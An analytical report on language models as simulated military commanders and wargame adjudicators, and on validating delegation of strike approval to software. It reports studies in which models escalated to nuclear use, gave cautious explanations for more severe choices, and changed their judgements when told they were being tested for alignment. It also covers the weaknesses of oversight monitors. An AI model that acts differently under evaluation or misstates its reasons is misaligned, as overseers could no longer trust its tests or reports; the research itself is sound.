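Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran the most detailed early comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats that were crowding an American carrier group. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate a team's discussion and choose from the same 21 actions that the human teams had. Each model played 80 games in each configuration.

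GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, where a match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the action was chosen. This is a lenient test with samples of this size. If the experts took an action in 50% of games and the model in 65%, a standard test would detect the difference only about four times in ten. The count also gives every action equal weight, although GPT-3.5, which had the most matches, was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats.

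The researchers also varied the circumstances, which is closer to what an analyst of command needs. China's posture affected the choices of the experts and all three models, the weapon's accuracy affected none of them, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5's choices. An analyst would therefore have drawn the same conclusions about these three factors from GPT-4 or GPT-4o as from the experts.

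The models failed to represent differences between people. Describing all members of a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the models' choices. An analyst could not have used these models to find out how a more cautious officer would affect a headquarters. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed in their discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as having a "farcical harmony".

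Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. This moved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but GPT-4o further away, and it made all three choose more actions in total than the experts. Discussion length thus resembles the settings Wynn and colleagues adjusted in the ELICIT agents, where improving one match could worsen another. OpenAI has long since replaced all three models, so the results do not describe any system an armed force would now choose.

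Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared newer models with groups of graduate students in four teaching simulations, which covered the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same briefings and menus of actions. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

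| Model | First round, 63 decisions | Second round, 45 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

The menus had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that range in the first round, but none did in the second. Since a campaign lasts many rounds, a model that resembles people only at the start is of limited use as a simulated commander.

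The first-round figures are hard to interpret because a single group of students made each choice. Agreement of 54% is as good as anyone could expect if a second group would have agreed with the first only half the time, but poor if it would have agreed 90% of the time. A study with several groups in each role could measure how often groups agree. The players were also students rather than officers, and several of the models already have successors.

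All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, but their written explanations mostly stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk. An analyst who read only the explanations would have thought the models were more cautious than they were.

### Where escalation comes from

Rivera and colleagues drew attention to the possibility that language models make crises worse. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a simulated nation used nuclear weapons. All five models are now obsolete, and the researchers warned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the results.

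*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95% of games. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached each level.

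| Model | Nuclear signals | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models also had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them.

These figures partly reflect the game rather than the models' temperaments. The 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two cases. In both, it had chosen a lower level of attack, but the simulation's random accidents, which replace an action with a more violent one, turned its choices into all-out war. Payne's prompts also gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, so a model playing that leader was partly repeating its instructions when it wrote that its unpredictable reputation was an asset.

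The scenario mattered at least as much. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. An analyst who had tested it only in open-ended games would have called it passive. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the scenarios' other features.

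League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue. They let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves in their own words. The players avoided war in the first version and again in the second, in which Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the analysts instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

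League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition, but say that their few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Their game also used free text, whereas Payne's used a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether players choose from a menu and whether the game sets their goals. This would separate the effects of the menu and the set goals for that model at modest cost.

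A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), does separate the effect of the model from the effect of the question. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying which country the model advised and whether the text stressed a threat to that country's survival. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that also supplies language models to the US military.

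Given the same questions in the crisis scenarios, the Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of answers, while GLM, also Chinese, did so in 23%. But seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate for three models. Because the scenarios have no correct answers, the study cannot show whether the models were wrong to treat North Korea differently.

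Repeating a question often changed the answer too. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If a model gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would still agree on about 43% of prompts, but at least four would agree on 84%. Consistency must therefore vary between prompts, with steady answers to some and nearly evenly split answers to others. A single game is weak evidence of what such a model would do in the next one.

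Other experiments have varied a single feature of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes the first nine rounds of a crisis and asks the model only for the tenth decision, so that only the language varies. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion.

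The direction of such effects may be more reliable than their size. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* found that changes to its games moved the risk of war in the same direction in each model, although the models differed in how often they went to war. An analyst might therefore trust a language model to show that deadlines make escalation more likely, but not to estimate how often it occurs. Even this requires the model to respond to the facts in the simulation as it does elsewhere.

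### Different judgements under test

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that adding one sentence to the prompt can change how much weight models give to different factors when deciding whether to start a war. Chupilkin asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. Each scenario set five factors to low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did the same with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

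The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are newer than those in the other studies of players. With the extra sentence, the average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The table shows each factor's effect on the ratings in standard deviations, because the ratings covered a narrower range under test.

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
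|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims became the most important factor for 12, mainly because the weight on success fell. The small rise in the weight on civilian victims could be due to chance.

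This is a serious problem for validating a candidate by simulation. Suppose an army accepts a model for ranking strike requests because it put the risk to villagers first in every simulated battle. If the model did so because it recognised a test, it might put the chance of destroying the launcher first in a real headquarters. More simulations would not expose the difference, because each one is another test. The analyst also cannot subtract a fixed correction, because the sentence changed the order of the priorities as well as the overall score.

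A language model that stands in for a commander is less exposed to the risk of behaving differently in other settings, because it is used only in the simulation. If the analyst matches its decisions to those of officers and then keeps the prompt the same, its behaviour elsewhere does not matter. But if someone later adds a sentence to the prompt, perhaps to explain the purpose of a new study, its decisions could stop matching the officers'.

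The experiment was limited because the sentence was unusually direct and the scenarios were bare lists. The results also don't show that any model was trying to deceive. Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones. Leaving out the sentence may not hide the test, since earlier research cited in the paper found that models can often recognise an evaluation without being told. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences, but the agents led fictional nations named after colours, which may have revealed that it was a test.

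Human players also know they are in a game, but armed forces have long experience of how officers behave in both exercises and operations, and they have no such experience with a new language model.

### AI adjudicators

Many of these simulations also use a language model as the adjudicator, which decides what happens after each move. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the adjudicator, using 378 actions from nine games about a security incident involving AI agents. For each action, a player states the chance of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and changed only who set the target.

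In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll for the strength of the player's arguments, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowed to use its own judgement, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

Epstein then had each adjudicator rule on the same actions again. The amount of freedom the models had mattered more than the choice of model. When they could only adjust the rulebook's number, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of the outcomes and Gemini changed 6.1%. When they set the target freely, they changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed more of the outcomes than repeating the same one, but only by about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

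Each game had 42 actions, so a free adjudicator would change about six or seven outcomes in a repeat. If these changes go either way at random, the number of successes typically shifts by about two. A simulated commander's lead of two successes over another in one such game may therefore be due to the adjudicator. Checking the overall success rate would not reveal the problem, since a panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but raised the total number of successes by only eight.

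Epstein measured whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were right. A rulebook gives perfectly consistent rulings even if it is wrong about war. The players also followed a fixed script, so the experiment does not show how an early ruling would change later moves. In a live game, one different outcome could change what both commanders do afterward, as small changes in force size did in the non-monotonic combat models.

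### How modellers validate these agents

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers that use interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, which meant judging whether the behaviour looked human or resembled a known social pattern. Some used another language model as the judge. Most papers drew their conclusions from a single run, and none carried out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary.

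The search ended in March 2025, before most of the experiments described here. Jensen et al. and Chupilkin have since repeated every prompt and varied the conditions systematically. Their studies measure how language models behave but do not compare the models with people, so the reviewers' main complaint remains unaddressed.

Realistic language can make validation harder. An officer who reads a fluent order in the correct format may accept the simulated commander that wrote it, even though the order's style doesn't show whether the commander approves the right strikes. Larooij and Törnberg found the same mistake in simulations of social media. Researchers checked whether the posts read like human ones, but they were studying how a platform's algorithms affect its users, which required knowing when users react to one another.

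A language model's wrong decisions are also harder to trace than those of Das's rule-based air-defence agent. The model can give an explanation, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. The reviewers add that models tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they impersonate people, and sometimes invent facts, so an agent may act on a message it never received.

Past battles are much less useful for testing a language model, because its training data probably included accounts of them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. If a language model reproduced the British losses in the Falklands, the analyst could not tell whether it had simulated command realistically or repeated the history from its training data. League and Dawson propose starting from an exact historical situation and changing it step by step to find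 out when the model stops reproducing the historical record.

### The case for language-model commanders

The strongest argument for these agents is that they can do things nobody wrote a rule for. A language model that can write its own orders might lend assets to another commander, as officers playing WISE did, or it might ask for more information or propose a ceasefire. An analyst looking for ways a new command arrangement could fail would value such surprises, even if some of them were unrealistic.

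Language models also make games quicker to repeat. League and Dawson estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, where human players manage dozens in months. The analyst can give every AI player the same background and change one instruction at a time, which is impossible with people. League and Dawson argue that the fair comparison is with human players, who have biases of their own and tend to take more action in a game than they would in reality.

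Sceptics reply that the purpose of a wargame is to study human behaviour. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie argue that wargames produce fundamentally human data, because players bring their professional experience and attitudes to risk. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people forget things and bear grudges, and that drawing on far more information than any expert makes a model a worse substitute for one. These are good objections to using a model as a stand-in for a person, but they have little force when the model plays an opponent meant to find flaws in a plan, or when the model is itself a candidate system that the army wants to test.

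Running a language model many times reduces random error but not bias, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale because it adds the same weight each time. Suppose officers approve 50% of a set of strike requests and the model approves 70%. A hundred independent runs would put the model's rate at 70%, give or take nine percentage points, and 10,000 runs would narrow that to one point. Neither would bring the estimate closer to 50%, and only a comparison with officers would reveal the error.

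In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) show a practical way to use both kinds of agent. Their simulation of the market for AI models can use either written rules or language models for strategic decisions, while fixed rules handle everything else. They run the rule-based version many times for statistics, and the language-model version a few times to check the direction of the results and read the reasons given for decisions. They present the output as hypotheses to test rather than predictions. An analyst could do the same with the divisional headquarters, keeping the queues and delays identical in both versions. If the language model approved strikes that the written rule refused, the analyst could put those requests to real officers.

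## From a simulation result to a decision to delegate authority

A commander considering whether to let software approve strikes has to decide before anyone has seen the division operate that way. A simulation can score the new arrangement in advance, but a higher score justifies delegation only if several assumptions about people, software and the enemy also hold. One NATO research group has added simulated machine team members to abELICIT to study such decisions.

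### Machine colleagues in abELICIT

NATO's SAS-143 group studied operations in which several organisations work together without a single chain of command. Its *Agile Multi-Domain C2* (2018) defines a non-human intelligent collaborator (NIC) as an artificial entity that acts autonomously alongside people, so that each complements the other's decisions. A NIC must also understand complex ideas relevant to its task, adapt to its surroundings and have some social skills, so a program that only sorts strike requests by distance would not qualify.

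In its preliminary hypotheses, the group expected organisations that give decision rights to machines to be more agile, meaning they succeed in a wider range of circumstances. It also expected them to be more efficient while an operation goes to plan, but less efficient once the situation changes. The group further hypothesised that giving decision rights to machines does not move an organisation in the C2 approach space, whereas Richard and colleagues hold that AI agents move it along all three dimensions.

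In slides introducing ELICIT, Alberts explains that SAS-143 was experimenting with agents that represent NICs to study mixed teams of people and machines. One question on the slides is "How much autonomy should be delegated to NIC?" The group wrote eight scenarios, one for each combination of low or high dynamics, complexity and dependence between organisations. The only results shown are for runs labelled "All Humans".

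Alberts (2020), in *Agile Multi-Domain Command and Control*, expected the group's final report in mid-2022, and NATO has since published it. C2COE, a NATO centre for command and control, announced the report in *Agile Multi-Domain C2 of Socio-Technical Organizations in Complex Endeavors*, which gives no findings about machine colleagues. These accounts contain no result that a commander could cite on how much autonomy to delegate, though the full report may. Any such result would need careful interpretation, because the standard abELICIT agents never misread a clue.

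Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, argues that armed forces should decide explicitly which decision rights they give to machines. Armed forces generally keep robots under direct human control, but they rarely think of the software inside their networks as holding decision rights. Alberts describes a machine's autonomy in terms of the decisions it may make and whether someone can override it. An override is useful only if somebody is monitoring the situation, has the necessary information and can still communicate with the machine.

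Alberts also distinguishes simple decisions, in which the machine chooses between given alternatives, from complex ones, in which it has to generate them. Software can handle large numbers of simple decisions fairly easily, but uncertainty and the need to interpret incoming information make a decision harder. An officer asked to approve a strike has only to answer yes or no, but must first judge an uncertain report about a launcher near a village. Alberts thought major research was needed to establish what mental abilities each level of autonomy requires. A simulated commander modelled only by a delay and an error rate does not address that question.

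### Two models, opposite advice

The two-stage approval example shows how much a decision can depend on the model. Let p be the chance that a decision comes in time and e the chance that a timely decision is wrong. A right decision in time earns one point, a wrong one costs c points, and a late one earns nothing. The average score per request is

p[(1 − e) − ec] = p[1 − e(1 + c)].

Suppose that c = 5, that officers get 2% of their timely decisions wrong, and that the software decides instantly but gets 6% wrong.

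| Who decides | p | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, in either headquarters | 0.463 | 0.02 | 0.407 |
| Software, slow-relay headquarters | 0.556 | 0.06 | 0.356 |
| Software, slow-decision headquarters | 0.833 | 0.06 | 0.533 |

Both models fit the division's record of total delays equally well, but the division should keep the officer if the slow-relay model is correct and delegate if the slow-decision model is correct.

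The models favor different choices only when c, the number of points lost for a wrong decision, is between about 2.8 and 8.1. Below that range the software scores higher in both headquarters, and above it the officer does. A commander who thinks that one wrong strike outweighs ten right decisions can therefore choose the officer without finding out which headquarters the division has. With c = 5, the software matches the officer if its error rate is 4.4% in the slow-relay headquarters or 8.5% in the slow-decision one.

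To get from a score of 0.533 to a decision to delegate, an analyst needs five premises:

1. The model represents the headquarters as it works now.
2. The model represents the software as the division will use it.
3. People will go on working as they do now after the division delegates.
4. The enemy will not adapt.
5. The measure of merit captures everything that matters to the decision.

Read strictly, none of these is likely to be true. The analyst can still ask how far each can fail before the advice changes.

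### The headquarters as it works now

Timestamps for each stage of ten requests would usually be enough to show which of the two models is right. But both models assume that requests follow the official route. Alberts reports, from case studies and anecdotes, that commanders and staff usually believe their C2 approach is working as intended even when the organisation is using a different one.

An analyst who builds the model from an approval chart may therefore simulate procedures that the real headquarters doesn't follow. This premise is the easiest of the five to check, because someone can trace a few dozen requests through the headquarters and note who actually handled them.

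### The software as the division will use it

An analyst can often run the actual software inside the simulation and count its mistakes, and so measure the 6% error rate instead of guessing it, at least if the software doesn't change.

AI agents may change over time. Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, extracted 240 practices for testing and evaluating military AI, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions that testers make about the system under test, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them. The table's second column applies each assumption to an agent that ranks strike requests.

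| What testers assume | How the agent could weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two similar changes to the queue have very different effects, because one delays a strike on a launcher about to fire |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which reports to look up |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's target list joins the network after the tests |
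| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | A small difference in the first search leads to a different ranking |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent remembers last week's strikes and ranks differently, although its version number is the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent drifts towards requests that it can process quickly |
| Parts behave in combination as they did alone | One agent's guess reaches the next agent as a fact |
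| An operator can supervise the system | Forty rankings change while the officer has time to check ten |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the argument connecting test results to behaviour in the field. An army can complete every test its rules require and still have little reason to expect the tested system to behave the same way next month.

They think that the public record does not support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. An army could claim that an agent is fit for one bounded role, such as ranking requests to strike launchers in open country. It could check the steps the agent took as well as its final answer, since an acceptable ranking may come from an invalid search. A separate program could block certain actions before they happen, such as approving any strike within a set distance of a village.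 Testers could also measure how much the agent's output varies between runs on the same requests.

Some of these checks have their own weaknesses. Language models can review an agent's steps in bulk, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting the agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the models' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They also report that the claimed effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents in multi-agent systems were smaller than the variation between runs.

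The review infers the eight weaknesses from how agents and tests work, not from experiments, and classified programmes may already have better methods. It identifies human supervision as a problem but doesn't assess ways to test it. Its narrower claims are still a useful guide for modellers. If analysts measure a 6% error rate on requests involving launchers in open country, they should simulate delegating only those requests.

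### How people change after delegation

The third premise is open to the Lucas critique, the objection that people adapt when a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government then raises inflation deliberately, workers and firms come to expect it, and unemployment may not fall.

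The relay officer in the slow-decision headquarters might also adapt by checking each request more carefully, because no person will check it afterwards. If this raises the average relay time from 2 minutes to more than 5.7, the software's score drops below the officer's original 0.407. A less careful relay officer would pass on more requests that the software is bad at judging.

Lucas's remedy was to model whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive their behaviour from that. Agent-based models suit this approach. A modeller can replace the fixed 2-minute relay with a rule for how carefully the relay officer checks, depending on who decides next. Transmission times and reading speeds will probably carry over to the new arrangement. The checking rule is much less certain, because the division has no record of officers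 working with the software. SAS-143 asked how a NIC would affect people's decisions and risk-taking, and whether they would accept it having decision rights.

Acceptance of human-robot teams could depend on who is in charge. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed robots than in teams where a machine gave the directions. Alberts notes that even between people, delegating a decision right does not ensure that anyone will exercise it.

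Models also tend to leave out over-reliance on a machine's advice. The US Department of War promises that Agent Network will only recommend decisions, which an officer must approve. If the slow-relay headquarters used this arrangement, with the officer spending half a minute on each recommendation, the score would depend on how many of the software's errors the officer corrected. Correcting half of them gives a score of 0.434, better than the officer or the software achieves alone. Approving everything gives 0.339, worse than either. The officer has to correct about 36% of the errors to match an officer working without the software.

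A high approval rate would not show which case the division was in. Richard and colleagues point out that officers approve more recommendations both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording when officers reject a recommendation and why. They also cite research in which people with more automated systems performed better in routine work but recovered less well when the automation failed.

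Loss of skill makes such failures worse. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (NATO STO, 2024) summarises a review that found 38 factors affecting how fast people lose skills they don't practise. Suppose that after a year of delegation in the slow-decision headquarters, the officer needs 12 minutes instead of 8 and makes errors in 5% of timely decisions. On a morning when the software is down, the headquarters scores 0.265, about a third less than before the division bought it. If that happens on one morning in ten, the average score is still 0.507, well above the officer's original 0.407. But the enemy may be able to choose when the software fails, and would probably choose the morning of an attack.

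Trials with operators can test some of this directly. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH, in which battle managers work with AI software. Runway, an Australian air force learning site, reports that in DASH 2 this teaming made battle-management decisions significantly faster without replacing the operators' judgement. According to its summary, which gives no figures, the AI produced more recommendations than people did, faster and with comparable accuracy.

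If the software in the approval example matched the officer's 2% error rate, it would score 0.489 in the slow-relay headquarters and 0.733 in the slow-decision one, so the results of both models would favour it. Establishing that accuracy would take a fairly large trial. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 6% one, the analyst needs about 370 decisions from the officers and as many from the software. DASH 2 tested recommendations to operators who still made the decisions, so it is better evidence for advice than for delegation.

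Such trials are hard to arrange. NATO STO (2022) describes a plan to test an AI command tool in a major NATO exercise in 2020, but the exercise was cancelled because of the pandemic and the researchers had to wait for another one in 2022. C2COE expects human-machine teaming to make command more adaptive, resilient and effective, but more trials of this kind are needed to test that forecast.

### An enemy who responds

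Hepworth and colleagues consider a thinking adversary one of the main differences between military and civilian uses of robots. An enemy has good reason to look for weaknesses in a military robot's software, whereas a road does not change to confuse a self-driving car.

If launcher crews respond to the faster strikes from the slow-decision headquarters by leaving after an average of 5 minutes instead of 10, the software's score falls from 0.533 to 0.457, which is still above the 0.407 that the officer scored against the slower crews. If the average falls below 3.5 minutes, the gain disappears. The division might not be able to get back to 0.407 by returning the decision to the officer, who would score only 0.242 if the crews kept leaving after 5 minutes.

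Physical limits restrict how the enemy can respond. If a crew needs at least 4 minutes to fire, pack up and drive away, it can't eliminate the software's advantage by leaving earlier. An analyst can also have a person or a language model play the enemy and search for other responses. For example, the enemy might use decoys to push the software's error rate above 8.5%, the point at which the software loses its advantage. The search can show that a plan for delegation is fragile, but it can't show that the enemy has no better response.

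### What the score leaves out

The score counts a strike on the wrong target and a refusal to strike the right one as equally bad, though a commander might consider the first far worse. A modeller can weight the two errors separately. Rare disasters are harder to account for, because they may barely change an average.

Two programs can have the same average score even if one fails badly on the one morning in twenty when the enemy uses the camouflage. In the slow-decision headquarters, with 40 requests a morning, the first program gets 6% of its timely decisions wrong every morning. The second gets 2% wrong on ordinary mornings and 82% wrong when the enemy uses the camouflage. Both score 0.533 on average, but on the bad morning the second program makes about 27 wrong decisions in time to act on them.

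A ten-morning trial would include enough requests to measure an ordinary error rate fairly well. But it would have a 60% chance of never encountering the camouflage, in which case the second program would look as accurate as the officer. Reporting the worst morning as well as the average would reveal the difference only if the simulation included the camouflage.

A score does not measure legal responsibility. If the rules require a person to judge every strike near a village, the division cannot delegate those strikes, however well the software scores. Some writers worry that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which nobody is accountable for a machine's decision. Hepworth and colleagues reject this, because people make a chain of decisions before a force deploys any such system. Someone can therefore be held responsible, but nobody in the chain may have known enough to prevent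 a particular mistake. One purpose of assigning responsibility is to make sure that somebody has that knowledge.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control", in which an operator oversees a machine and can intervene, with "meaningful human command". A commander would state the intent and the limits, and the machine would act within them, as a subordinate does under mission command. They compare the principles of mission command in Western armies with Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines can meet them.

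| Principle | Can a machine meet it? | Reason that Hepworth and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot return it |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Researchers disagree about whether it extends from technical to ethical matters |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can limit a machine's actions, but uncertainty in battle makes it harder to apply |
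| Mission orders | Yes and no | Simple tasks translate well, but broad missions contain implied actions |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | In complex settings the machine may misread the intent or go beyond its limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can quantify a risk and choose a course of action |

The assessment also gives a yes for competence. Its answers are judgements rather than test results, and they predate today's language-model agents, which can interpret a written order far better than the machines of 2020. The yes for risk acceptance seems too generous. In the approval example, software can choose the highest-scoring option once someone has set c = 5, but setting c amounts to accepting a risk, and the commander has to do that.

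Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct control wastes a machine's speed and breaks down when the enemy jams the link. Others want to keep it, and Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes a NATO research report that finds broad consensus on the need for meaningful human control. In the approval example, giving an officer in the slow-relay headquarters one minute on average to correct the software lowers the share of timely decisions from 0.556 to 0.505. Correcting about 18% of the software's errors would make up for the delay. Without a working link, the officer cannot correct any, and the only safeguard left is a limit the commander set in advance.

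### What a comparison can do without

Defenders of these models can reply that the commander has to decide anyway. A commander who relies on experience alone also makes assumptions about the relay, the software's errors and the enemy, but nobody else can examine them. If one officer favours the software and another opposes it, writing down the model may reveal that the first thinks decisions take eight minutes and the second thinks they take two, which they can settle by timing some decisions. Explicit assumptions don't guarantee a better decision, and people may trust a number given to three decimal places more than they should, but others can at least correct the assumptions.

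Choosing between two options also takes less knowledge than predicting how either will perform. Let T be the target's average stay and d the officer's average decision time. The relay stage affects the officer's score and the software's by the same factor, so it cancels out of the comparison. With the error rates and cost used above, the software scores higher if

(T + d)/T > 0.88/0.64 = 1.375,

or in other words if d is more than 37.5% of T. When targets stay for 10 minutes on average, that means an officer who takes more than 3.75 minutes. To predict the number of timely decisions, the analyst would need to know the relay time as well.

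The cancellation works only if the relay and the targets are the same under both options. If a relay officer checks differently or a crew leaves sooner under one option, the missing information affects the comparison again. More complicated models may also be non-monotonic, so a small shared error could change which option performs better. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for small changes to a simple, well-observed task, and weakest for a reorganisation of the whole headquarters.

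### Uses that survive the objections

A division can also use the model to look for ways to get the same benefit without delegating authority. In the slow-relay headquarters, a radio that halved the relay time would raise the officer's score from 0.407 to 0.524, compared with 0.356 for the software. The analyst would still have to confirm that the relay is slow and that the radio would halve the relay time, but the division can make both checks without giving up a decision right.

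Even if the simulated score is inaccurate, the division can also use the model to decide what to measure first and which problems to look for in an exercise. In the approval example, the first thing to measure is the officer's decision time as a share of the target's stay, followed by the software's error rate. An agent-based version with more officers and requests can reveal queues that overflow or approvals that pile up at one desk, which the staff can then check for in an exercise.

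If the division goes ahead, it can use the break-even values to decide when to review the decision. Richard and colleagues argue that approval to field an agent should be a continuing process, with an expiry date for the evidence and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The division could order a review if the software's error rate approached 8.5%, the relay slowed towards 5.7 minutes or launcher crews began leaving much earlier. Each limit assumes that nothing else changes, so the review should come well before any of them is reached.

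A cautious division would start by having the software judge real requests while officers still made the decisions. This would measure the software's errors without exposing anyone to them, though it would not show how the relay officer or the enemy would react to delegation. If the results were good, the division could delegate strikes on launchers in open country for a limited period. It would keep timing each stage and have officers regularly decide some requests without the software to stay in practice.
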